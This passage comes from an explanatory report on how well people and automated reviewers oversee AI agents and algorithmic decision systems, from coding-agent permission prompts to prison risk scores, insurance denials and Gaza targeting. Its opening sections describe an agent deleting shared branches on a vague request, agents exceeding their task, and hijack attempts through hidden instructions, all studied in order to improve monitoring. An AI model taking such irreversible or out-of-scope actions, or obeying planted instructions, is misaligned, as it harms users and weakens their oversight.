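5. **Return to the user.** After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

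The reviewer has to judge both whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

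OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area with limits on which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. When the agent asks to do something outside it, Auto-review sends the request to a second agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's own use:

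| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. With OpenAI's Auto-review, only three did, which fits the company's estimate of about 200 times fewer stops. Auto-review approved 99% of requests, compared with the 97% that Claude Code users approve, so a high approval rate is no stronger evidence of carelessness in people than in software. In a test, Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task.

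According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex ends the turn after the automatic reviewer issues three denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, also calls its reviewer Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures can't measure the reduction, because the 7% is a share of chats and the other two are shares of actions.

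Cursor made automated review the default for new users, and Anthropic did the same for several Claude Code plans in August 2026. By 12 November, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. The figures on manual approval in Claude Code therefore mostly describe behavior under an earlier default.

#### How good the replacement is

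Anthropic compared the two arrangements in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This supports the tester experiment, but users chose their own mode, and the work may have differed between modes. The comparison across all sessions could also be quite different if the safety systems flagged a larger share of sessions in one mode.

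Outside firms ran some of the tests, in partnership with Anthropic or on commission. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted harmful actions in recorded coding sessions, and the automated reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude agents in auto mode through instructions hidden in material they read, and none succeeded. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so if repeats tend to turn out alike, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%.

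In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for confirmation do not make people behave safely. But he also noted that the automated reviewer missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists hijacking.

A university study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), has since found less favourable results on a different kind of error. The reviewers in three coding agents approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the permitted scope when the user's request left the limits unstated, but 8% to 26% when it stated them. An automated reviewer may be good at detecting plainly destructive commands and still lack the information to enforce a limit that the user never stated.

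When the automated reviewer keeps blocking an agent, the decision goes back to a person, who may not examine the actions closely. In one condition of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, to the participant. Seeing fewer prompts did not make participants stricter. They approved 46% of the seven, slightly more than the 40% approved by the group that decided on all 18 actions.

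### Have users stopped overseeing, or started monitoring?

These figures could mean that users have largely given up oversight, since they approve almost everything, create blanket permissions and miss dangerous commands. They could also mean that users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and correcting it. Anthropic takes the second view and uses it to argue against rules that would make people approve every action.

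Anthropic reports that interruptions and auto-approval both rise with user experience. This is the main evidence that users monitor their agents, but it is indirect because it doesn't show whether the people who turn off manual approval are the ones who interrupt. Half of the experienced users could be running agents unattended while the other half interrupt more often. Comparing interruption rates in sessions with and without manual approval would be more informative.

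Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean less oversight either, if there is less to correct. Among Anthropic staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Independent surveys suggest that many developers monitor their agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. These are self-reports from volunteers, who may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The high rate of pushback in *SWE-chat* is stronger evidence because it comes from recorded behaviour. That rate hardly varied with how much of the code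 the agent wrote.

Developers seem to watch coding agents mainly for bad work, so they could miss a dangerous command that is part of otherwise good work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the user requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Anthropic's list of reasons for interruptions shows a similar pattern.

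A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so carefully reviewing the finished code doesn't make up for approving actions without close review. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected the agent's line-by-line changes were more careful with four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, but the survey can't show whether inspecting the changes made them more careful.

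Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate by using more safeguards either. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval habits for seven types of action. More autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations, and with greater use of safeguards in none. Among people who knew of security incidents involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

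The evidence best fits a mixture of the two readings. Many users still supervise the direction and quality of the work, but human approval seems to be a weak check on individual dangerous actions, and monitoring has not clearly replaced it. It is uncertain exactly how weak the check is, because the most striking numbers come from companies that sell the automated alternative. The weakness itself is better supported, since independent surveys also find that many users approve actions without reading them closely.

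Records could at least let someone discover a harmful action later. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did. By contrast, OpenAI (2026) says it logs approval decisions and tool results when running Codex internally. When security software raises an alert, an AI system examines these logs and passes its analysis to the company's security team.

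## How often do officials and clinicians reject an automated recommendation?

Officials who sign off automated risk scores appear to accept them about as often as programmers accept approval prompts. The reported acceptance rate is about 95% for two Spanish systems, one used in prisons and one in policing. By contrast, staff at an American child-protection hotline rejected a third of the strongest recommendations they received, and doctors dismiss most of the drug-safety warnings on their screens.

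These rates are hard to compare because "rejecting" means something different in each setting. The public-sector systems are also fairly simple statistical scores, most of them designed more than a decade ago.

### Risk levels in Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Staff record risk factors such as past violence, drug use and family support, and a formula converts them into risk levels for five events: self-harm, violence in prison, breaching a sentence or leave, reoffending, and violent reoffending. The levels inform decisions about leave, parole and treatment. About a hundred staff, called "validators", confirm or correct the result.

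In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan justice department, said the validators' decision matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is the usual figure for agreement, but it is an estimate from an interview and isn't based on a count. Camps also didn't say whether a case is a whole assessment or one of the five levels in it. If staff changed one level in 5% of assessments, they would have changed only 1% of all levels.

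The department could probably produce an exact override rate, since the prison computer system shows whether staff changed a level, and Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an official audit of the algorithm, drew on 220,672 assessments from 2010 to 2021. The audit's table of "discrepancies" compares the auditors' reconstruction of the algorithm with the recorded results to check that the reconstruction was accurate, so its figures, such as 2.53% for one of the formulas, are not override rates.

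Alemán Aróstegui (2023), in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, interviewed prison staff, judges and others about how risk levels are corrected in practice. According to the prison service, staff who disagree with a level should change it directly, as a team, and give reasons. Most of the staff interviewed said that levels are rarely changed, and some said never. The validator usually makes any change alone. Of the two validators interviewed, one changed levels regularly, in both directions, while the other changed them very seldom and only upwards. An average of 95% could therefore hide large differences between prisons.

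Override counts miss some disagreement. One validator first looks for changes to the recorded evidence or risk factors that would produce a different level, and corrects the level itself only if that fails. Two interviewees said that staff sometimes word the evidence to make a particular rating more likely. In both cases, the final level matches the algorithm's even though a person has influenced it.

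Staff can also disagree with a level by ignoring it. They may recommend leave for a prisoner rated high risk, provided they have a plan for managing the risk. Several interviewees saw no need to correct a level they did not intend to follow. The 95% therefore measures agreement about the risk level, and staff may depart from the algorithm much more often when they decide what to do with the prisoner.

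An uncorrected level can still do harm later, because the judge who rules on leave usually sees it too. Alemán Aróstegui interviewed three people from the courts, and only one knew that staff could correct the result. One judge reasoned that if staff recommend leave but don't lower a high level, the level must deserve some weight. This judge therefore took an uncorrected level as endorsed by staff, even if they had meant to disregard it.

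#### Is 95% agreement too high?

RisCanvi's predictions are often wrong. The audit found that the full version of the tool rated 81% of the people who later reoffended as medium or low risk, and 6% of those who did not reoffend as high risk. These figures alone do not show that validators, who change 5% of levels, miss most of the errors.

But a failed prediction isn't necessarily one that a reviewer should have changed. If ten prisoners each have a 30% chance of reoffending, "medium" may be the right rating for all ten, even though about three will reoffend. The error rate *e* in the earlier formula covers outputs that were wrong at the time of review, which a failed forecast may not have been. A fairer test would compare prisoners who got the same rating from the algorithm and check whether those whom staff moved to a higher level reoffended more often than the rest.

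One obstacle to such a test is that the prison service doesn't regularly record who has reoffended, because the legal rules are complicated and applying them by hand takes time. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) wrote a program that applies the rules and used it to label more than 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019. They used the labels to train better models, but the labels could also help to grade the validators' corrections.

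The override rate also leaves out prisoners with no current score, since there is no up-to-date recommendation for officials to accept or reject. Assessments are valid for six months. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

RisCanvi was still in use in 2026. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led its design, writes in Cervelló Donderis (2025), *I Jornadas de Investigación en Criminología*, that the justice department is carrying out the audit's recommendations, which include a new predictive model. If the department adopts that model, the old agreement figure will be of little use for judging it.

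### Police protection and job centres

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence against women who have reported a partner or former partner. The score determines how much protection they get, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) states that the score "remains unaltered 95% of the time", citing a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona.

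A little later, Eticas restates this as 95% of police *officers* choosing not to alter the score, which is a different claim. If 100 officers each handled 100 cases and changed five scores, they would have kept 95% of the scores, but every officer would have changed some. The first version is probably right, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also describes the 2014 figure as a share of cases.

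AlgorithmWatch adds that officers could raise a score by hand, but does not mention whether they could lower one. If they could only raise scores, the 95% acceptance rate includes every case in which an officer thought the score was too high but could not change it. A one-way override makes sense when underestimating the danger could lead to a death, but it makes the acceptance rate a poor measure of how often officers agreed with the score.

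The figure is now twelve years old, and outsiders have had little chance to update it. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), the government had released no comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

The profiling system in Poland's job centres, mentioned earlier, shows why a high acceptance rate may not mean that staff trust a system. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, each answer in a computer-based interview earned between 0 and 8 points, and the result placed the person in one of the three profiles. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, puts the shares of people in each profile at 2%, 65% and 33%. People in the third profile were less likely to get help.

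In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that it should change. Advisers in those centres who accepted a profile may well have done so without believing in it. Advisers could also have changed a person's points without a formal override, by choosing a different one of the 22 fixed answers to the question about the person's main obstacle to finding work.

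The system ended in 2019 through political and legal action, after unemployed people complained and the country's human rights commissioner referred it to the Constitutional Court. The commissioner objected mainly that parliament had not specified by law which data the tool could use.

### A fault that tested the reviewers

Planting errors in automated recommendations could show whether officials notice them, but doing so in cases about children at risk would be unethical. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced such errors by accident, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed what happened.

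Workers at the county's hotline decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a call about possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on public records about the people involved. One part of the score predicts whether authorities will remove a child from the home. If that part reaches 18, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

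For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the inputs, such as counts of past events, so workers saw some incorrect scores. The errors were usually small but occasionally large. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been. They left out calls the law required the county to investigate and calls linked to open investigations, because workers had no choice in those. This left 11,802 referrals.

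If workers simply followed the tool, they would treat calls with the same displayed score alike, whether or not the score was correct. They did not:

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed as "mandatory", all | 66% |
| Displayed as "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | Around 30% |

Workers and their supervisors rejected 34% of the "mandatory" recommendations, and 43% of the mistaken ones. For calls with middling scores, they were about twice as likely to order an investigation when the true score was higher than the displayed one. When a call should have been labeled "mandatory" but its displayed score was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated it about as often as calls that had the label.

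The tool changed which calls workers investigated. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified as "mandatory", and afterwards 71%, while the share of all calls investigated stayed at about 45%. This rules out the possibility that workers ignored the tool completely, which could also have explained why they departed from it more often when it was wrong. Together, the two findings are good evidence that workers were reviewing the recommendations.

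The outcomes of investigations support the workers' judgement. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they treated calls with overestimated scores much like correctly scored ones. At the top, they rejected 43% of mistaken "mandatory" labels and somewhat under 34% of correct ones. These rates give a sensitivity (*d′*) of at least 0.24, compared with about 1.1 for the *EduPanel* experts. The comparison is rough because rejecting a correct score was not always a mistake. The score covers long-term risk, and a worker might have had good reason to think a particular call didn't need a visit.

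De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons the workers did well. They could still open the original records, which showed the missing history. They had learned to decide without a score. The tool also displayed no reasons for its score, and a neat summary of the faulty inputs might have persuaded workers to look no further. The study can't separate these causes, and it covers only one county up to the end of 2017. Staff who have always worked with a score might do worse.

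De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a similar accident in Maryland, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. As in Allegheny, reviewers caught errors in one direction better than in the other, so a single catch rate would have been misleading.

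Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on pretrial decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This widened the racial gap in detention after the scores were introduced. The Allegheny data showed no comparable difference by race or neighbourhood poverty.

### Why doctors dismiss so many warnings

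Prescribing software checks each order for problems such as allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations. Clinicians dismiss most of its warnings, whereas staff in prisons and police stations accept most automated recommendations. In both settings, people mostly do whatever lets them continue their work. A validator who accepts a risk level can move on to the next prisoner, but a doctor has to dismiss the warning to finish the prescription.

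Many dismissals are correct. The software may warn about a combination that a patient has taken safely for years, or an allergy that turned out to be an upset stomach. Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 warnings concern a real danger to the patient. Three imaginary doctors might respond like this:

| Doctor | Real dangers acted on | Warnings dismissed | Dismissals that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
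| Reads carefully | 45 of 50 | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| Dismisses 93.6% at random | 3 of 50 | 93.6% | 95% |
| Dismisses everything | 0 of 50 | 100% | 95% |

A doctor who dismisses warnings carefully can have the same override rate as one who dismisses them at random. Researchers often ask experts to judge whether each dismissal was appropriate, but when 95% of warnings are unnecessary, a doctor who dismisses them all unread is still right 95% of the time. The share of real dangers that the doctor acts on is far more informative. Measuring it requires examining the warnings the doctor accepted as well as the ones dismissed.

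A high override rate can therefore reflect as little thought as a low one. The rate also depends on the software, since people learn to click past a tool that is wrong 19 times out of 20. Removing the unnecessary warnings would lower the override rate even if doctors paid no more attention.

Clinicians who use AI to read medical images are in a different position, because they examine the same image and can form an independent opinion. Even so, the AI's mistakes misled readers in one of the two mammogram studies described earlier, though readers in the other often corrected them.

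### What makes disagreement more likely

One would expect people to disagree less when it takes more effort or when they have to justify it. These cases don't show a simple relationship:

| Recommendation | How often people rejected it | What rejecting it took |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi risk level | 5% or less, by an official's estimate | Written reasons and, in principle, the team's agreement |
| VioGén score | About 5% (2014) | Raising the score by hand |
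| Allegheny "mandatory" label | 34%, or 43% when mistaken (2016–17) | A supervisor's approval |
| Drug-safety warning | Usually | Often only a click |

Drug warnings fit the expectation, since they are easy to dismiss and usually wrong. Allegheny does not, because its workers rejected a third of the "mandatory" labels even though they needed another person's consent to do so.

The figures differ partly because they count different things. Allegheny's figure counts decisions about whether to investigate a call, and the risk score was only one consideration in those decisions. The county also had limited capacity to investigate, so workers had to turn down many calls. The Spanish figures count changes to the score itself. In Catalonia, staff enter the information the algorithm uses to calculate the risk level, and some told Alemán Aróstegui that they saw no reason to change the result if they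 had entered the information correctly. A count of how often Catalan staff recommend leave for high-risk prisoners would be closer to the Allegheny measure, and might well be higher than 5%.

The Allegheny workers could also check the score against the caller's account and the original records. Validators in Catalonia may have less information to check a score against. One of the two interviewed said that validators have little direct contact with prisoners, which makes it harder to spot details that don't fit. A psychologist told Alemán Aróstegui that staff can't challenge the result because they don't know how the algorithm weighs each factor.

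The error rate also matters, but for most of these systems no outsider can measure it at the time of review. An agreement rate of 95% could therefore mean that officials reached the same view on their own or that they deferred to the score. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) used an experimental design that can separate the two. Participants, some of them professionals, first predicted the risk of reoffending by themselves and could then revise their answer after seeing the estimate of an algorithm based on RisCanvi. Prisons could use the same design on a small sample of real cases to distinguish independent agreement from deference.

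## How long do reviewers spend on each decision?

Few organisations will ask staff to judge real cases before seeing the automated recommendation, but many already know how long their reviewers take. These times can show that a review was too short to be proper, though a longer review may still be inadequate. Organisations can work out how short is too short by comparing the times with reading speed.

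### The reading-time test

Adults read silently at about 240 words a minute, so reading a 1,000-word file takes about 4.2 minutes (250 seconds), not counting time to weigh the contents. At that speed, a reviewer who decides in 30 seconds has read at most about 120 words.

The test depends on a fair estimate of what the reviewer needs to read. The length of the whole file can be an overestimate, because an experienced doctor may go straight to one blood result. A better measure is the length of the shortest passage that would reveal the kind of error the reviewer is there to catch.

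The average review time also limits how many files reviewers can have read. If reading a file takes at least *m* seconds and reviewers spend *a* seconds per file on average, they can have read at most *a*/*m* of the files. With an average of 25 seconds and a minimum of 250, that is 10%. The limit holds even if reviewers spent several minutes on a few files and approved the rest without reading them.

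Published handling times come from different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Times when a reviewer opened and decided each case | The time for each case | Includes interruptions, and misses reading on paper or another screen |
| Working hours divided by cases decided | The longest possible average | Hides differences between cases |
| Reviewers' own estimates | What a reviewer remembers as usual | Depends on memory and on who agrees to talk |

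Dividing hours by cases is especially useful when reviewers sign decisions in batches, since no individual times then exist.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, a large American health insurer. The records concerned PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), software that compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that justify it. If the codes don't match, a company doctor signs the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

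ProPublica attributes the 1.2 seconds to Cigna's documents but doesn't show the calculation. At that rate, all 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours. One former Cigna doctor said it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 ...", or 0.2 seconds each.

The number of denials per doctor provides a check that doesn't rely on either figure. Cigna's scorecards credited one medical director with 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. Those months had about 40 working days, or 320 hours. Even if the doctor did nothing else, the average denial took at most

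320 × 3,600 ÷ 121,000 ≈ 9.5 seconds.

One doctor had an average of 9.5 seconds per denial, and could have read no more than 4% of the files if each contained 1,000 words. A colleague with more than 80,000 denials had at most about 14 seconds for each, and another with more than 63,000 had at most about 18. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

Cigna responded that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks. The check happens after treatment, so it affects who pays, not whether the patient gets care. Cigna also said the process uses no algorithms or AI. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

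In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna told the court that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate but did not give another. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

If that account is right, a doctor might need to read only 30 words or so, which takes about 7.5 seconds. The doctor with 121,000 denials could have reviewed them all at that pace in about 250 of the 320 hours. In 1.2 seconds, a doctor can read about five words. If the disputed average is really several seconds, Cigna's description could be accurate, but if it is 1.2, the doctors can't have checked even the codes in most cases.

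A doctor who only compares codes also repeats the software's check. This might catch a malfunction, but not a case where the list is wrong for a particular patient. ProPublica describes a man whose doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test for bone pain. The test confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the man's records showed no deficiency before the test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified.

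#### The lawsuit and California's rule

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' sign-off was enough. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plans' plain language.

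The judge also allowed a claim under a California law that lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed and competent health professional, deny care as medically unnecessary. The provision sets no minimum review time, but the judge treated the time spent as relevant, reasoning that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage, the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling is not evidence that the 1.2-second figure is correct. The judge also sided with Cigna on several points, dismissing the claim for unpaid benefits and finding that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six named patients.

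By August 2026, two named patients remained in the case. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and an earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. No court has yet decided how long the doctors spent on each decision.

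### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The evidence is thinner for Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza as potential bombing targets. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine, reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of people with little human oversight. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), an intelligence source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. Early in the war, officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind the machine's choice.

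Twenty seconds is enough to read about 80 words, so an officer could check one simple fact, such as the target's sex. But that check would miss the errors +972 described. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), +972 put Lavender's error rate at 10%, with examples such as a person who had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited a phone number. A man marked by mistake for either reason would pass the check, even if officers had a full minute for it.

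According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Israeli military says that the system's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. This is consistent with the 20-second figure in the testimony, because an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision, however little they checked.

The Conversation notes that the report relies on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence and that a Guardian report used the same ones, so the two reports don't independently confirm each other. Readers can't tell what each source's job was or whether their units were typical. Common Dreams reports that a source called B., who may be the person who gave the 20-second figure, told +972 that verification took "just a few seconds". The source of the 20-second figure was describing their own conduct in unflattering terms, which makes invention less likely. But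 the figure is still one person's recollection, and unlike in the Cigna case, there is no public log or count of targets per officer to compare it with.

### What appeals can show about nH Predict

Another American insurer, UnitedHealth, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts the care patients will need after leaving hospital. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors' judgement about necessary care, despite knowing that it had a 90% error rate. There is no published figure for how long reviewers spent on each decision, and the patients' case relies partly on appeals.

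The 90% comes from denials that patients appealed. According to Healthcare Dive, the lawsuit alleges that over 90% of those denials were overturned. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Applied to 100,000 denials, these figures give:

| | Denials |
|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 180 |
| Appealed and upheld | 20 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 |

Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. It would be 90% only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone who was denied. They may have had unusually strong cases, which would make the overall rate lower, but other patients with equally strong cases may have been too ill to appeal.

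A denial may be overturned because the patient sent in new evidence, even if the first reviewer was careful, as Cigna argues about its own appeals. An appeal can also uphold a wrong denial, as the vitamin D case shows. Appeal results can't show whether a doctor or a tool made the original decision, which is the central dispute in the nH Predict case.

UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators at the company's subsidiary naviHealth, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that care is necessary, the company says, they pass the case to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually.

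This arrangement could provide real review, but the number of doctors isn't enough to show that it does. If each of the 122 doctors had six hours a day for reviews, together they would have 732 hours, enough for 1,464 cases at half an hour each or 7,320 at six minutes each. An outsider who knew how many cases these doctors decide could calculate an upper limit on their average time per case, as with Cigna.

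The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left open whether UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions. It required the company to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, staff incentives and its internal AI Review Board. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth introduced the two together, it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the tool and how much to stricter reviewers.

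In August 2026, the parties had yet to file expert reports or argue over whether the case could proceed as a class action, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

### How staffing limits handling time

An organisation can estimate handling time before it deploys a system. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day and sends 5% of them to people, who need six minutes for each:

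- 10,000 × 5% = 500 cases
- 500 × 6 minutes = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours
- 50 hours ÷ 6 working hours per reviewer = 8.3 reviewers

Eight reviewers would almost be enough, and nine would be slightly more than enough. The table shows how much time reviewers would have for each case if they had to finish all 500 every day, and how much they could read if they spent all that time reading.

| Reviewers | Time per case | Words they could read |
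|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 min 46 s | 1,380 |
| 6 | 4 min 19 s | 1,040 |
| 4 | 2 min 53 s | 690 |
| 2 | 1 min 26 s | 350 |

If each file contains 1,000 words, six reviewers barely have time to read them, and almost none to think. Two reviewers can read only about a third of each file, however conscientious they are. Their manager might still receive a report that people reviewed all 500 cases.

The two reviewers could insist on six minutes per case, but they would then finish only 120 cases a day and the queue would grow by 380 a day. The organisation could instead cut the share of outputs it sends them from 5% to 1.2%, but those 380 cases would then take effect without review.

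The time available for each case can also fall without staff cuts. If an update makes the system less certain and it escalates 10% of outputs instead of 5%, eight reviewers have as little time per case as four had before, assuming the same volume of outputs. An organisation that sets staffing only at launch may not notice the change unless it tracks cases per reviewer.

At six minutes each, reviews of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 30,000 hours. A doctor who spent six hours a day on reviews would complete 240 hours of them in 40 working days, so Cigna would have needed 125 doctors. According to ProPublica's figures, three doctors handled at least 264,000 of the denials.

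Cigna had a financial reason not to hire more reviewers. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for a denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor review the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million in medical costs, or about $135 per denial. Reviewing each of those claims the usual way would probably have cost more than the denials saved.

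## Why do people who could intervene fail to, and what helps?

Reviewers who have time to read a file may still accept a wrong recommendation. Some trust the system too much, and others approve out of habit or lack the information to judge. Errors may be so rare that reviewers stop noticing them, and a reviewer who does notice one may be afraid to say so. These causes need different remedies. For example, reducing caseloads doesn't help a reviewer who is afraid of their manager.

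### Trusting the system too much or too little

Automation bias is the most familiar explanation. According to aviation research cited by the EDPS, people tend to ignore contrary evidence or not look for any after a computer offers a solution, especially when time is short. This could explain why the radiologists in the mammogram study mentioned earlier did worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

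But people don't always defer to a system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with professionals who make hiring and lending decisions (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The study took place online, with small cash payments at stake instead of real jobs and loans, although the EDPS calls it a field experiment.

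The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they could repay money lent to them. The researchers used the results to train software to predict who would perform well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. Those with AI saw its grade for each applicant. The researchers warned users of the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

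Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. But even when its recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They followed the fair version of the AI no more often than the generic one.

The recommendations still affected who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair version, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. The generic version favoured men and Germans, and people who used it discriminated against women and Italians.

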